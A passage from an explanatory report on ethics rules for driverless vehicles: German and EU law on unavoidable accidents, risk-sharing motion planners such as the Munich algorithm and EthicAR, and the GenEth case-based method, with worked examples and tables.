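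- (b) where it cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, takes account of their importance and gives the highest priority to human life;
- (c) where it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, applies no further weighting based on personal characteristics.

Parliament passed the law on 20 May 2021. Its amendments, in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), left these three clauses unchanged but changed the definition of the minimal risk condition. The government's draft had defined this as a state that gives the greatest possible safety to other road users and third parties. Parliament added the vehicle's occupants, which matters to passengers if a bus stops on a fast road.

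Much of Rule 9 is missing from section 1e. The section contains no ban on offsetting victims against one another, no permission for programming that reduces their number, and no special protection for uninvolved people. The examples of age, sex and constitution appear only in the government's explanatory notes. Clause (c) is also narrower than the commission's rule, because it covers danger to life but not lesser injuries, such as those from most falls inside a braking bus. A system that gave extra weight to a younger passenger's broken arm would not obviously breach the clause, although the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment might still prohibit it.

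The German government based the clauses on the constitutional guarantees of human dignity, life and bodily integrity. It argued that a general provision was a better way to limit programming, because a law listing individual dilemmas would always have gaps. In Rule 8, the commission had doubted that anyone could write general rules for true dilemmas. The government's provision is consistent with that doubt because it excludes some reasons for a choice without prescribing the choice.

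The Act is more definite about everyday driving. If a vehicle can continue only by breaking traffic law, it must enter a minimal risk condition and propose a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor", who may approve it. The explanatory notes cite a traffic light stuck on red as an example. The vehicle must refuse any manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people.

### People inside and outside the vehicle

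The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), an ordinance from June of that year, adds some of the missing detail. If the vehicle can save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of people outside, it may not prioritize protecting the occupants over protecting those people. Two months later, the European Commission put a similar clause into Regulation 2022/1426, the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The table compares the EU text with the German rules that came before the ordinance.

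| Question | Commission's rules, 2017 | Section 1e, 2021 | EU regulation, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human life | Above animals and property | Highest priority | Highest priority |
| Personal characteristics | No distinction in any unavoidable accident | No weighting where lives are at stake | No weighting where lives are at stake |
| Number of victims | No offsetting, but general programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable | No clause | No clause |
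| People outside the vehicle | No sacrifice of uninvolved people | No clause | Must not rank below occupants |
| Vulnerable road users | As little risk as possible | No clause | Crash avoidance "should" take vulnerability into account |

The EU clause on people outside the vehicle is broader than the German one, which applies only when the occupants' own lives are in danger. It also avoids the question of who counts as uninvolved, because it covers everyone outside the vehicle. Both clauses stop a manufacturer from favoring its customers over people outside, but not from doing the reverse. The German ordinance also requires the vehicle to give the highest priority to the safety of road users, third parties and occupants alike, which, taken literally, puts no group above another.

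The European Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 but left these clauses unchanged. Except for automated parking, EU approval still depends on a small-series scheme that limits each vehicle type to 1,500 registrations a year.

### Standards for the whole drive

Two years before the EU regulation, a group of 14 experts had advised the European Commission to take a different approach. The group included Jean-François Bonnefon, a co-author of the Moral Machine paper. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) doubted that regulators could specify what a vehicle should do in each unavoidable crash. They would accept whatever it did, as long as it resulted from a fair distribution of risk throughout the drive. They also wanted vehicles to reduce existing inequalities on the road, for example by slowing down or leaving more room around cyclists,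 so that cyclists would not have to adapt to the vehicles.

Distributing risk fairly suits a motion planner much better than a list of prohibitions does, because the planner already compares small risks many times a second. However, somebody has to define a fair distribution, and the EU regulation does not. Its clause on vulnerability comes closest, but it does not specify how much more protection a cyclist should get than a car passenger.

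Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 has no clause on personal characteristics or the number of victims. It requires the transport secretary to issue a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety in Great Britain overall. The standard resembles the test for careless driving, which is whether someone drove worse than a competent and careful driver would. The Department for Transport began collecting evidence for the principles in June 2025, and the whole Act is scheduled to come into force in the second half of 2027.

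The UN regulation on automated driving systems, which sets a similar competent-driver standard, will take effect unless more than a fifth of the countries that are party to the underlying agreement object.

Such a standard is useful for judging whether a vehicle should have slowed down near a school, but it offers little help in a dilemma. Careful drivers seldom face one, and those who do react by reflex, so there is no settled practice for a vehicle to match.

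The EU regulation also suggests, as one possible measure, an overall limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. For a fleet of 1,500 buses running 16 hours a day, that is just under one death a year, whether the person killed is a passenger thrown to the floor or a cyclist hit by the bus.

### A child and an older adult

Suppose a driverless bus in Germany cannot stop in time. If it stays in its lane, it will hit an older man, and if it steers left, it will hit a child. Whoever it hits will probably die. Clause (c) forbids the bus to favour the child because she is young, or the man because of anything he has achieved. German manufacturers therefore may not program a preference for sparing younger people, which most Moral Machine visitors expressed.

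The law doesn't determine whom the bus hits. The bus could stay in its lane, give way to whoever is crossing legally, or choose at random, and none of these options depends on anyone's personal characteristics.

Injury estimates are harder to classify. Older people are more likely to die from an impact of a given force. If the software estimates the man's risk of death at 60% and the child's at 40%, a bus that minimises expected deaths would steer towards the child because the man is older. The Bundesregierung named physical constitution among the characteristics that a vehicle may not weigh, and frailty is part of that, although one could argue that predicting an injury is different from placing a value on a life. It would be legally safer for a manufacturer to use one injury curve for all pedestrians, even though this discards information that might save a life.

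Earlier in the encounter, the bus may treat the child and the adult differently. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr requires vehicles to predict how the people they detect will behave, and children are more likely to run into the road. The bus may therefore use a child's size as a reason to slow down sooner and avoid the dilemma. Clause (c) doesn't rule this out, because it applies only once the danger to one life or another has become unavoidable.

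### One pedestrian and twenty passengers

Suppose a woman steps in front of a bus with twenty standing passengers. Braking hard would save her but throw many of them to the floor. If they risk bruises and fractures while she risks death, clause (b) requires the bus to brake, because life ranks above every other interest. The ordinance supports this, since it requires the vehicle to avoid a collision if emergency braking or swerving makes that possible, and only swerving is subject to the condition that it not endanger occupants.

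For standing or unbelted passengers, the ordinance sets the same 2.4 m/s² limit as the EU regulation and allows similar exceptions. Its only example of an exception is a vehicle in which everyone happens to be seated and belted. This gives engineers little help in deciding how hard a bus may brake when some passengers are standing or unbelted.

Falls can also kill. Suppose, again with invented figures, that hard braking gives each of the twenty passengers a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal fall, and that the woman will certainly die if the bus hits her. The expected number of deaths from braking is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. If the bus must either brake or keep going before it is clear whether she will step out, braking reduces expected deaths only when the chance that she steps out is above 2%. Section 1e sets no such threshold. It also doesn't specify whether comparing the sum of twenty small risks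 with one large risk counts as offsetting victims.

In a more extreme version, the bus is about to go off a bridge with all twenty on board and can save them only by mounting the pavement and killing the woman. The commission's rules forbid this, because the bus would be sacrificing an uninvolved person and weighing one life against twenty. The ordinance, which is binding, is less clear. It prevents the bus from ranking her protection below the passengers', but a planner that gave all 21 people equal weight would still drive onto the pavement. To rule that out, a court would have to rely on the constitution and the reasoning in the 2006 ruling.

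### Public preferences and the constitution

These rules can be criticized for ignoring what people want. If citizens therefore refuse the vehicles, as Awad and colleagues feared, any lives that safer driving would have saved will be lost.

German lawyers have a strong argument, as far as rights are concerned, that a survey majority cannot make one person's life worth more than another's. Article 1 of the constitution makes human dignity inviolable, and Article 79 prevents even a constitutional amendment from removing that principle. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving acknowledged that philosophers and constitutional lawyers dispute the 2006 judgment's absolute ban on sacrificing innocent people, but thought lawmakers should respect the ban.

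Bigman and Gray's surveys showed that Germany's rules may conflict less with public opinion on age than the Moral Machine suggested. The wider gap is over numbers, because people in those surveys still preferred to save the larger group, and that preference conflicts with the ban on offsetting victims.

The constitutional reply is also weakest there. The 2006 case was about soldiers deliberately killing identifiable passengers. A bus manufacturer that writes braking software years before a crash is in a different position, as the commission recognised when it allowed for programs that reduce everyone's risk.

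### How an inspector could check

In Germany, the Federal Motor Transport Authority handles approval. A manufacturer applying for approval declares that its vehicle meets the requirements and submits a safety concept and a catalogue of test scenarios. The authority picks tests from that catalogue, may introduce artificial faults, and must include drives in real traffic. The test cases must be able to show that the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. These rules do not guarantee that anyone will test a situation in which the vehicle must choose between two people. Where the authority cannot yet test a technical requirement, the explanatory notes to the 2021 bill allow it to accept the manufacturer's declaration for a transitional period.

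The European Commission's research centre published a guide for approval authorities, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, edited by Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024). It includes long appendices on scenarios and on the credibility of simulations, but offers no guidance on the part of the regulation that contains the ethics clauses.

The ban on using personal characteristics is probably the easiest clause to check. German manufacturers must give the authority access to software and algorithms on request, so an inspector could see whether the perception system labels people by age or sex and whether the planner receives those labels. Removing the labels would not prove compliance, because a learned system can infer age from height or gait.

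An inspector could therefore run the same simulated emergency twice, changing only the pedestrian from an adult to a child, and see whether the vehicle takes a different path. Small biases would take many runs to find. If the vehicle swerved in 50% of the runs with an adult and 52% of those with a child, an inspector would need about 9,800 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That many runs would be feasible in simulation but not on a test track. The inspector would also need to find the cause of any difference, since the vehicle might only have predicted, reasonably, that the child would keep running.

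Checking that human life has the highest priority is much harder. The clause cannot mean that safety always outweighs delay, because every moving vehicle puts somebody at some risk. Without a numerical limit on acceptable risk, an inspector can catch a planner that would hit a person to avoid a parked car, but not one that passes cyclists slightly too closely.

German law requires the vehicle's keeper to store data such as its position, speed and acceleration in a crash. The EU regulation requires a record of when emergency operation began and ended. Neither list mentions the paths the planner rejected or their scores. Without those, an investigator can establish what a bus did but cannot tell whose safety the planner prioritised. Germany has had few such cases so far. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, many cities were running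 public-transport trials in May 2026, but Level 4 vehicles had not yet entered service in significant numbers.

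## A Munich motion planner that shares out risk

The experts who advised the European Commission in 2020 wanted vehicles to distribute risk fairly, but they did not say how to calculate fairness. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich (TUM) tried to do so in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2023. Their motion planner estimates the risk each possible path poses to each nearby road user, then compares the paths using five ethical principles. Geisslinger's 2024 doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, corrected one of the planner's formulas and tested three of the principles separately.

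### From candidate paths to individual risks

The planner first generates many candidate paths for the next two seconds, which differ in how far the vehicle moves sideways and its final speed. A neural network then predicts where other road users will go, based on up to two seconds of their past movement, the traffic around them and an image of the road layout. For every tenth of a second, it gives each road user's most likely position and a bell-shaped spread of probability around it. The collision probability, p, is the share of that spread that falls within the area the vehicle would occupy on the candidate path.

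The planner also estimates how badly a collision would hurt each party. It starts with the sudden change in speed that road user A would undergo in a collision with B:

Δv(A) = m(B) / (m(A) + m(B)) × √(v(A)² + v(B)² − 2 v(A) v(B) cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. A second formula converts the change in speed into harm, on a scale from 0 to 1:

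H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The Munich researchers fitted the constants to US crash records, with one set for people inside vehicles and another for unprotected people such as cyclists. The constant c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is hit. H is the probability of a serious injury or worse, so a death and a badly broken leg count the same. The model leaves out property damage, age and sex.

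Suppose a 12-tonne bus travelling at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist travelling at 15 km/h, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by about 35 km/h and the bus's by 0.3 km/h, so the model assigns almost all the harm to the cyclist.

Multiplying p by H gives the risk at each moment. The planner uses the highest value along the path as that road user's risk, R, rather than the sum, because the risks at successive moments are not independent.

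Next, the planner sorts the paths into four classes: valid, above the ceiling on acceptable risk, heading for a collision, and physically impossible. It considers only the best class that contains any paths. For valid paths, the cost function adds risk, comfort and mobility (progress towards the destination). If there are no valid paths, it counts risk alone. The vehicle starts along the path with the lowest cost, and the planner repeats the process a moment later.

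### Five principles as formulas

With n road users, the principle of lowest total risk, which the researchers call the Bayes principle, uses the average:

J(total) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

Equal treatment uses the average difference in risk between pairs of road users:

J(equal) = sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs / number of pairs

Priority to the worst-off looks at the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is:

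J(worst) = (largest Hᵢ)^γ

Harm values are usually far larger than risks because they leave out the small probability of a collision. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks the harm values to a similar size.

The responsibility principle gives each road user a value r, from 0 up to but not including 1, for their part in creating the danger:

J(resp) = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ

In Geisslinger's corrected version, the complete risk score is:

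J(risk) = w(total) J(total) + w(equal) J(equal) + w(worst) J(worst) − (w(total) / n) J(resp)

Together, the first and last terms multiply each person's contribution to total risk by 1 − r, so someone with an r of 0.3 counts at 70%. The original formula did not divide the last term by n. With three road users, anyone whose r exceeded one third would have counted negatively in the combined term, which would have rewarded the planner for endangering them.

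Three things can raise r: breaking a traffic rule, using a heavy vehicle, and having had more opportunity to prevent the collision, as the rear driver usually has in a rear-end collision. To detect rule-breaking, the planner calculates the area each road user could legally reach and assigns them responsibility for a collision outside it. It cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one fleeing an attacker. It might also give less weight to the risk to a child who runs into the road, and it could not make an exception for her because it is designed to ignore age.

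The fifth principle, the ceiling, requires a path's risk to be no higher than a value R(max). For this check, the planner combines the vehicle's own risks from several possible collisions:

R = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂)…

The ceiling is weaker than a hard constraint, because the planner may exceed it when every available path does.

### Three paths, three different choices

The principles can easily favour different manoeuvres. In this invented example, a self-driving car with one passenger is overtaking a cyclist as another car approaches, and it is too late to drop back. The self-driving car can pass close to the cyclist, pass wide by crossing the centre line, or delay and then speed through the narrowing gap. Risks are in units of 1 in 100,000, and bold marks the lowest value in each of the last four columns.

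| Path | Cyclist | Passenger | Oncoming driver | Total risk | Highest individual risk | Average difference | Greatest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 6 | 1 | 1 | **8** | 6 | 3.3 | **0.5** |
| Wide | 2 | 4 | 4 | 10 | **4** | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Late | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | **0** | 0.9 |

The close pass has the lowest total risk but puts three quarters of it on the cyclist. The wide pass has the lowest maximum risk to any one person. The late pass spreads risk most equally, although all three people would be safer with the wide one.

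The Munich planner's own version of priority to the worst-off would also choose the close pass, because it compares how severe the harms are and ignores how likely they are. The wide pass could end in a head-on crash with a harm of 0.8, while the worst outcome of the close pass is a harm of 0.5 to the cyclist. The probability of the head-on crash is 5 in 100,000, compared with 12 in 100,000 for hitting the cyclist. Geisslinger acknowledges the general objection that the principle can accept a likely injury to avoid a slightly worse one that is almost certain not to happen.

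When the criteria favor different passes, the planner's choice depends on their weights. If the score includes only total risk and equality, the planner chooses the late pass when total risk has less than 44% of the weight, the wide pass between 44% and 75%, and the close pass above 75%. Changing the weights can triple the cyclist's risk even if the traffic predictions stay the same.

### Who gained and who lost in simulation

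The researchers tested the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a simulator with city, country and motorway traffic from regions including Europe, the United States and China. Some came from recordings, and others were invented to be dangerous. The team compared the planner with a selfish one that minimised only the risk to its own vehicle and a standard one with no risk term. In the original tests, the ethical planner's own vehicle faced about as much risk as the selfish planner's, while other people, especially vulnerable road users, faced less.

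Geisslinger later repeated the tests with different weights and added up the harm from the simulated crashes. Because harm is the probability of a serious injury, each total is roughly the expected number of serious injuries. The figures for other vehicles are Geisslinger's total for everyone outside the vehicle minus the total for vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Own vehicle | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Everyone |
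|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Ethical (three principles) | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |

The selfish planner nearly halved the harm, so most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one cut harm to vulnerable road users by 56% but raised it by 6% in its own vehicle and 34% in other vehicles. Overall harm fell by only 2%, so the ethical planner mainly shifted harm from people outside vehicles to people inside them.

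Minimising total risk alone did almost as well for vulnerable road users as combining the principles, and slightly better for everyone else. This weakens the case for combining them, at least with these weights. Prioritising the worst-off, on its own, did more than three times as much harm to vulnerable road users as minimising total risk. The simulations produced few crashes, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

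The absolute numbers also do not predict injuries on real roads. Other road users in the simulator follow fixed tracks and never react, even if they are about to drive into the back of the test vehicle, so some crashes are unavoidable. The scenarios are also very hard. The winning planners in a 2023 CommonRoad competition solved only 36% of them in the first phase and 50% in the second. The researchers left the responsibility principle out of the tests because nobody in the simulation can respond to danger.

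Geisslinger also found that the selfish and ethical planners' paths looked almost the same in any single scenario. An inspector who watched a few test drives would probably not be able to tell which planner was in control.

### Who chose the weights

In the 2023 paper, the researchers gave the principles equal weights as an example and argued that the final values should come from a social consensus. Geisslinger then used an online survey, the Ethical Vehicle Experiment, to look for better values. The survey followed the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people judge fairness better when they do not know which position they will occupy.

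Each of its nine questions described two people and two ways of dividing risk between them, without mentioning traffic. In one, option A gave the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and the second person no risk. Option B gave the first a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm, 1.0. Both options have a total risk of 0.48, but B divides it more equally, while A avoids the worst injury. The participant's choice shows which principle matters more to them.

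Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the survey software found the combination that best fitted all nine answers. The average weights were 53% for total risk, 35% for the worst-off and 12% for equality, and Geisslinger used these in the later simulations. If the worst-off principle is left out of the overtaking example, the planner chooses the wide pass under equal weights but the close pass under the survey's weights. Including the principle would only strengthen the latter choice.

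Some combination of the three principles matched all nine answers for 81% of participants, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. But the survey is a poor basis for a social consensus. Only 247 people gave usable answers, mostly after seeing the survey on LinkedIn or in the journal article. Four fifths were men, and most participants were German and in their twenties. The average also hides wide disagreement, since individual weights for the worst-off spanned about 85 percentage points.

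Nobody asked the participants how much delay a vehicle should accept to reduce risk. Geisslinger chose by experiment how much weight to give risk relative to speed and lane position, and did not optimise that weight.

### Uncertain injuries and a movable ceiling

The harm model can use only what a vehicle can detect, which excludes how many people are in another car, where they are sitting and which safety features protect them. The US crash data made impacts on the driver's side look worse than those on the passenger's side because the driver's seat is always occupied, so the Munich team corrected for this by treating both sides alike. The planner's collision probabilities cover errors in predicting other people's movements, but not errors in the vehicle's own sensors or steering.

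Mistakes in these estimates can change the choice of path. If the cyclist in the overtaking example would suffer twice the estimated harm, the total risk would be 14 for the close pass and 12 for the wide one. A planner that minimised total risk using the original estimate would choose the close pass, even though the wide one is less risky overall.

The gaps are more serious on a bus. The planner scores each vehicle as one road user, so fifty passengers count the same as one. It also counts only injuries from collisions, so it leaves out a standing passenger who falls when the bus brakes. Braking affects the comfort score, but the planner drops that score when no valid path remains, which is when a bus is most likely to brake hard. Operators would need to add a model of falls before using the planner on a bus.

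The ceiling is a sensible way to stop a vehicle from overtaking when it could safely wait, but the Munich researchers did not set a value for it. Geisslinger suggests using human driving as a benchmark, combined with studies of what people will accept.

A ceiling on the risk of each two-second plan also only loosely limits the risk of a whole journey. If the ceiling were one in a million, a vehicle that stayed exactly at it would cause a serious injury about once every 556 hours, since an hour contains 1,800 two-second stretches. The EU's suggested limit is one death per 10 million hours. Real vehicles would spend most of their time far below the ceiling, but only a separate limit on accumulated risk would guarantee that. If the ceiling were too low, plans in ordinary traffic would constantly exceed it, and the planner would keep dropping comfort and progress from its score.

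### Other people's view of the risk

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner soon after it appeared, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to the summary by Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they argue that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in certain situations. The three-path example confirms the second point.

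Tolksdorf and colleagues add an objection of their own, which is that the planner estimates risk only from the vehicle's perspective. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes someone through their blind spot and moves in ahead of them. The car knows its own plan and may rate the danger as low, but the other driver has no idea what is coming. Their alternative calculates one risk score from the vehicle's perspective and another from everyone else's, allowing for how well others can predict the vehicle. The planner then minimises the average:

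J(collective) = (J(own perspective) + J(others' perspectives)) / 2

The researchers simulated 683 scenarios at T-junctions, at merging points and on a US motorway. Compared with a planner that used only its own vehicle's perspective, the collective planner raised the risk to its own vehicle by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to others by 8.4% to 22.3%. A version that used only other people's perspectives had the worst overall results, because it put its own vehicle in too much danger. In one merging scenario, the collective planner took a narrow gap when other drivers could easily predict its movements, and waited for a wider one when they could not.

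Tolksdorf and colleagues' objection is only partly fair. They say the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly each party would be hurt, but its harm formula includes both masses and has a separate curve for unprotected people. The Munich planner does ignore other people's uncertainty. The collective planner has no tested model of that uncertainty either, so the researchers set it by hand to low, moderate or high. The percentages describe that planner's own estimates of risk, and the other vehicles never reacted, as in Munich's tests.

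### Vehicles that learn to drive

All these formulas assume that the software compares paths using a score that people can read. An end-to-end system may have no such score.

One possible solution is to use the formulas during training. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) does this with reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Its system, EthicAR, is rewarded for driving well while learning to keep a separate risk score below a fixed limit. In its ethical mode, that score combines Munich's formulas for total risk, equality and the worst-off, while in its selfish mode it covers only the danger to the system's own vehicle. Because dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, the training repeats them more often.

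Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR on 1,300 real traffic scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it in simulation on 75 others. The table compares EthicAR's average risks with those of a similar system trained without any penalty for risk.

| Training | Cost limit | Risk to own vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | None | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
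| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

Li and Okhrin conclude that protecting others also protects the vehicle. Their results support this at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but at 1.0 the selfish version kept its own vehicle safer. The results also varied a lot. The lowest figure for risk to others was 0.071, with a standard deviation of 0.074.

Ethical training did not always reduce the risk to others. When the researchers removed the part of the network that remembers earlier moments, ethical training at the strictest limit produced more risk to others (0.213) than selfish training did (0.158). The rewards also include implicit moral choices. Reaching the destination earns 25 points, hitting another vehicle loses 10, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist loses 15, the same as leaving the road.

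EthicAR is also not a full end-to-end system, because it is given accurate information about surrounding traffic and relies on a conventional planner to turn its decisions into smooth paths. The study therefore doesn't show whether the same training would work for a system that has to recognise a cyclist from camera images.

### Replanning when people have reason to object

Another option is to leave the planner unchanged and monitor what it does. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system based on the idea that an automated vehicle should respond to the reasons of the people it affects. The system scores how well the vehicle's behaviour suits a cyclist, who wants safety and comfort, a driver, who wants to save time, and a policymaker, who wants vehicles to obey the rules.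 Scores run from 0 to 1, and if any of them falls below 0.7, the system requests a new path.

For example, the driver tolerates ten seconds of following a cyclist closely. After that, the driver's score is:

score = exp(−0.2 × (seconds spent following − 10))

In the team's one simulated scenario, a car without this supervision stayed behind a slow cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With supervision, the planner temporarily lowered its penalty for using the oncoming lane when the driver's score fell below 0.7, after 11.5 seconds. The car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal in 18 seconds.

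This addresses a weakness of rigid rules, but the example is troubling because the driver's impatience triggered a breach of the traffic rules, and people in the oncoming lane had no score of their own. The policymaker's score stays above 0.7 until the car is nearly 1.8 metres over the centre line. A driverless car in Germany would first have needed its technical supervisor's approval.

A companion paper by Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, compares four possible paths in a similar situation. With equal weights for all three people, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Under these weights, a driver's lost time counted as much as a cyclist's safety. Small changes in the weights sometimes switched the choice of path abruptly. Suryana and colleagues suggest that their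 method could also check paths from an end-to-end system, since it needs only the paths, but they did not test this.

### Simulation and public roads

None of these planners is known to have driven on a public road. When the Munich paper came out, TUM's *Autonomous driving* (2023) reported that the planner had run only in simulation and that the university would test it in traffic with its research vehicle, EDGAR. It is unclear whether those tests took place. The team's open-source code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, is written for the CommonRoad simulator. The results for the collective-risk planner, EthicAR and the human-reasons systems also come only from simulation.

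## Deriving rules from judged cases: GenEth and a system for dilemmas inside buses

The Munich planner starts from general principles and applies them to each path. Designers can also work in the other direction, by collecting cases on which people agree and looking for a rule that fits them all. Casuistry, the old practice of reasoning from settled cases, is similar. A casuist with a new problem looks for settled cases that resemble it, asks which differences matter, and extends the old verdict as far as the resemblance allows, much as a common-law judge works from precedents. The word also means clever but unsound argument, a sense that owes much to Blaise Pascal's attack on Jesuit casuists in the 1650s. The method is open to this abuse because an ingenious reasoner can make almost any new case resemble a convenient old one.

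In *GenEth* (2014), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe a program that helps ethicists turn agreement about cases into a written principle. The Andersons wanted a general principle, which pure casuists do without, so that a machine could apply it to untested cases and cite it as its reason for acting. They expect ethicists to agree more readily on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another.

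### How GenEth turns verdicts into a principle

In the Andersons' driving example, a human driver is speeding, drifting out of lane or about to hit something, and the car's software has to decide whether to take control. An ethicist first lists the features that matter morally, and each becomes a duty to increase or reduce that feature. Each possible action then gets a whole number for every duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it.

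In one case, a driver travelling alone has a bale of hay ahead and no room to change lanes. The driver starts to brake, but the vehicle behind is so close that it will hit the car. The ethicist judges that the software should take control, presumably to drive into the hay instead of stopping.

| Duty | Take control | Leave the driver in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a collision | −1 | −2 | +1 |
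| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Keep to the speed limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | +2 | −2 | +4 |

GenEth learns from the last column, which shows how much better or worse the preferred action does on each duty than the alternative. Reversing all the signs gives a negative case, which must not satisfy the principle.

GenEth uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It starts with a principle that accepts every comparison and so treats all actions as equally good. It then raises the minimum difference required on one duty after another until the principle rejects every negative case. If the principle then also rejects a positive case, GenEth adds another clause that accepts it.

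The first two driving cases show the process. In the first, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicist would leave the driver alone. One condition is enough to fit this verdict, with Δ standing for the difference on a duty:

Δautonomy ≥ −1

In the second, the driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist would take control even though this costs 2 points of autonomy. The existing condition gives the wrong answer, so GenEth tightens it and adds an alternative:

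(Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1) or Δlane ≥ 1

The third case, a driver speeding to hospital with a passenger, already fits this principle and changes nothing. The hay bale is the fourth and requires a new clause. The last two are a driver far over the speed limit without an excuse and one who has not begun to brake for a person ahead, and in both the ethicist would take control. After all six, GenEth prefers one action to another if at least one of these clauses holds:

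- Δlane ≥ 1
- Δcollision prevention ≥ 1
- Δharm prevention ≥ 1
- Δspeed limit ≥ 1 and Δharm prevention ≥ −1
- Δlane, Δautonomy, Δspeed limit and Δharm prevention are all −1 or higher

The fourth clause stops the reckless speeder but lets the hospital trip continue, because slowing that car would reduce harm prevention by 2 points.

GenEth also detects contradictions. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to find a feature that distinguishes them or use a finer scale. Suppose ethicists want a bus to brake hard for a dog in one case but not in another with the same scores. If only the second bus is full of standing passengers, they would add a separate duty to limit the risk of falls on board.

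### What six cases leave out

The principle doesn't settle an invented seventh case, in which a driver swerves across the lane line to avoid a pedestrian. If the software took control, it would keep the car in its lane and hit her. Taking control is preferable under the first clause because it does better on lane-keeping, but leaving the driver alone is preferable under the third because it does better on preventing harm. When each of two actions is preferable to the other, GenEth ranks them as equal, so the software could do either. The same problem arises with Germany's ranking of life above property, because the principle gives neither the clause on collisions nor the clause on harm to people priority.

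If an ethicist entered the seventh case, GenEth would have to narrow the first clause. The Andersons acknowledge that six cases do not cover all of assisted driving, and their program suggests kinds of cases that might further refine the principle. But it cannot determine when there are enough cases, and a missing case may be discovered through a crash on a public road.

The Andersons chose logical clauses partly because they had proved, in earlier work on medical ethics, that simple weights cannot capture every relationship between duties. Simple weights are enough for their six driving cases, however. Giving a weight of 2 to staying in lane and to preventing harm, and 1 to each of the other duties, reproduces all six verdicts and also spares the pedestrian in the seventh case. The better argument for clauses is that people can read them. When the software acts, an engineer can find the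 clause that led to the action and trace it to the cases that produced it.

The clauses don't include probability. The Andersons leave it to whatever component turns an uncertain danger into a 1 or a 2, so much of the moral trade-off between likely small harms and unlikely large ones would happen outside the readable principle.

### Comparing GenEth with ethicists

To evaluate the principles, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal to compare a machine's answers with a person's. The ethicists' answers matched GenEth's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%. All five matched it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11. Refusal of treatment caused the most disagreement.

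The result is weaker than it looks. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth every time, and without those answers the figure drops to 85%. About 60% of the questions were also cases GenEth had learned from. Only two of the eight driving questions were new: a driver slightly over the speed limit, and the hay bale with nobody close behind. The test therefore shows mainly that other ethicists accepted the verdicts put into the system. It provides little evidence of how well the principle handles unfamiliar traffic. An ethicist could also agree with every answer but reject the principle behind it.

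The Andersons later applied the approach to eldercare, working with Berenz to test it in a simulated robot and a real one (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018). They believe machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. Eldercare suits this view because a care robot can often leave a disputed question to a nurse, which a bus travelling at 50 km/h cannot do.

### A system for dilemmas inside buses

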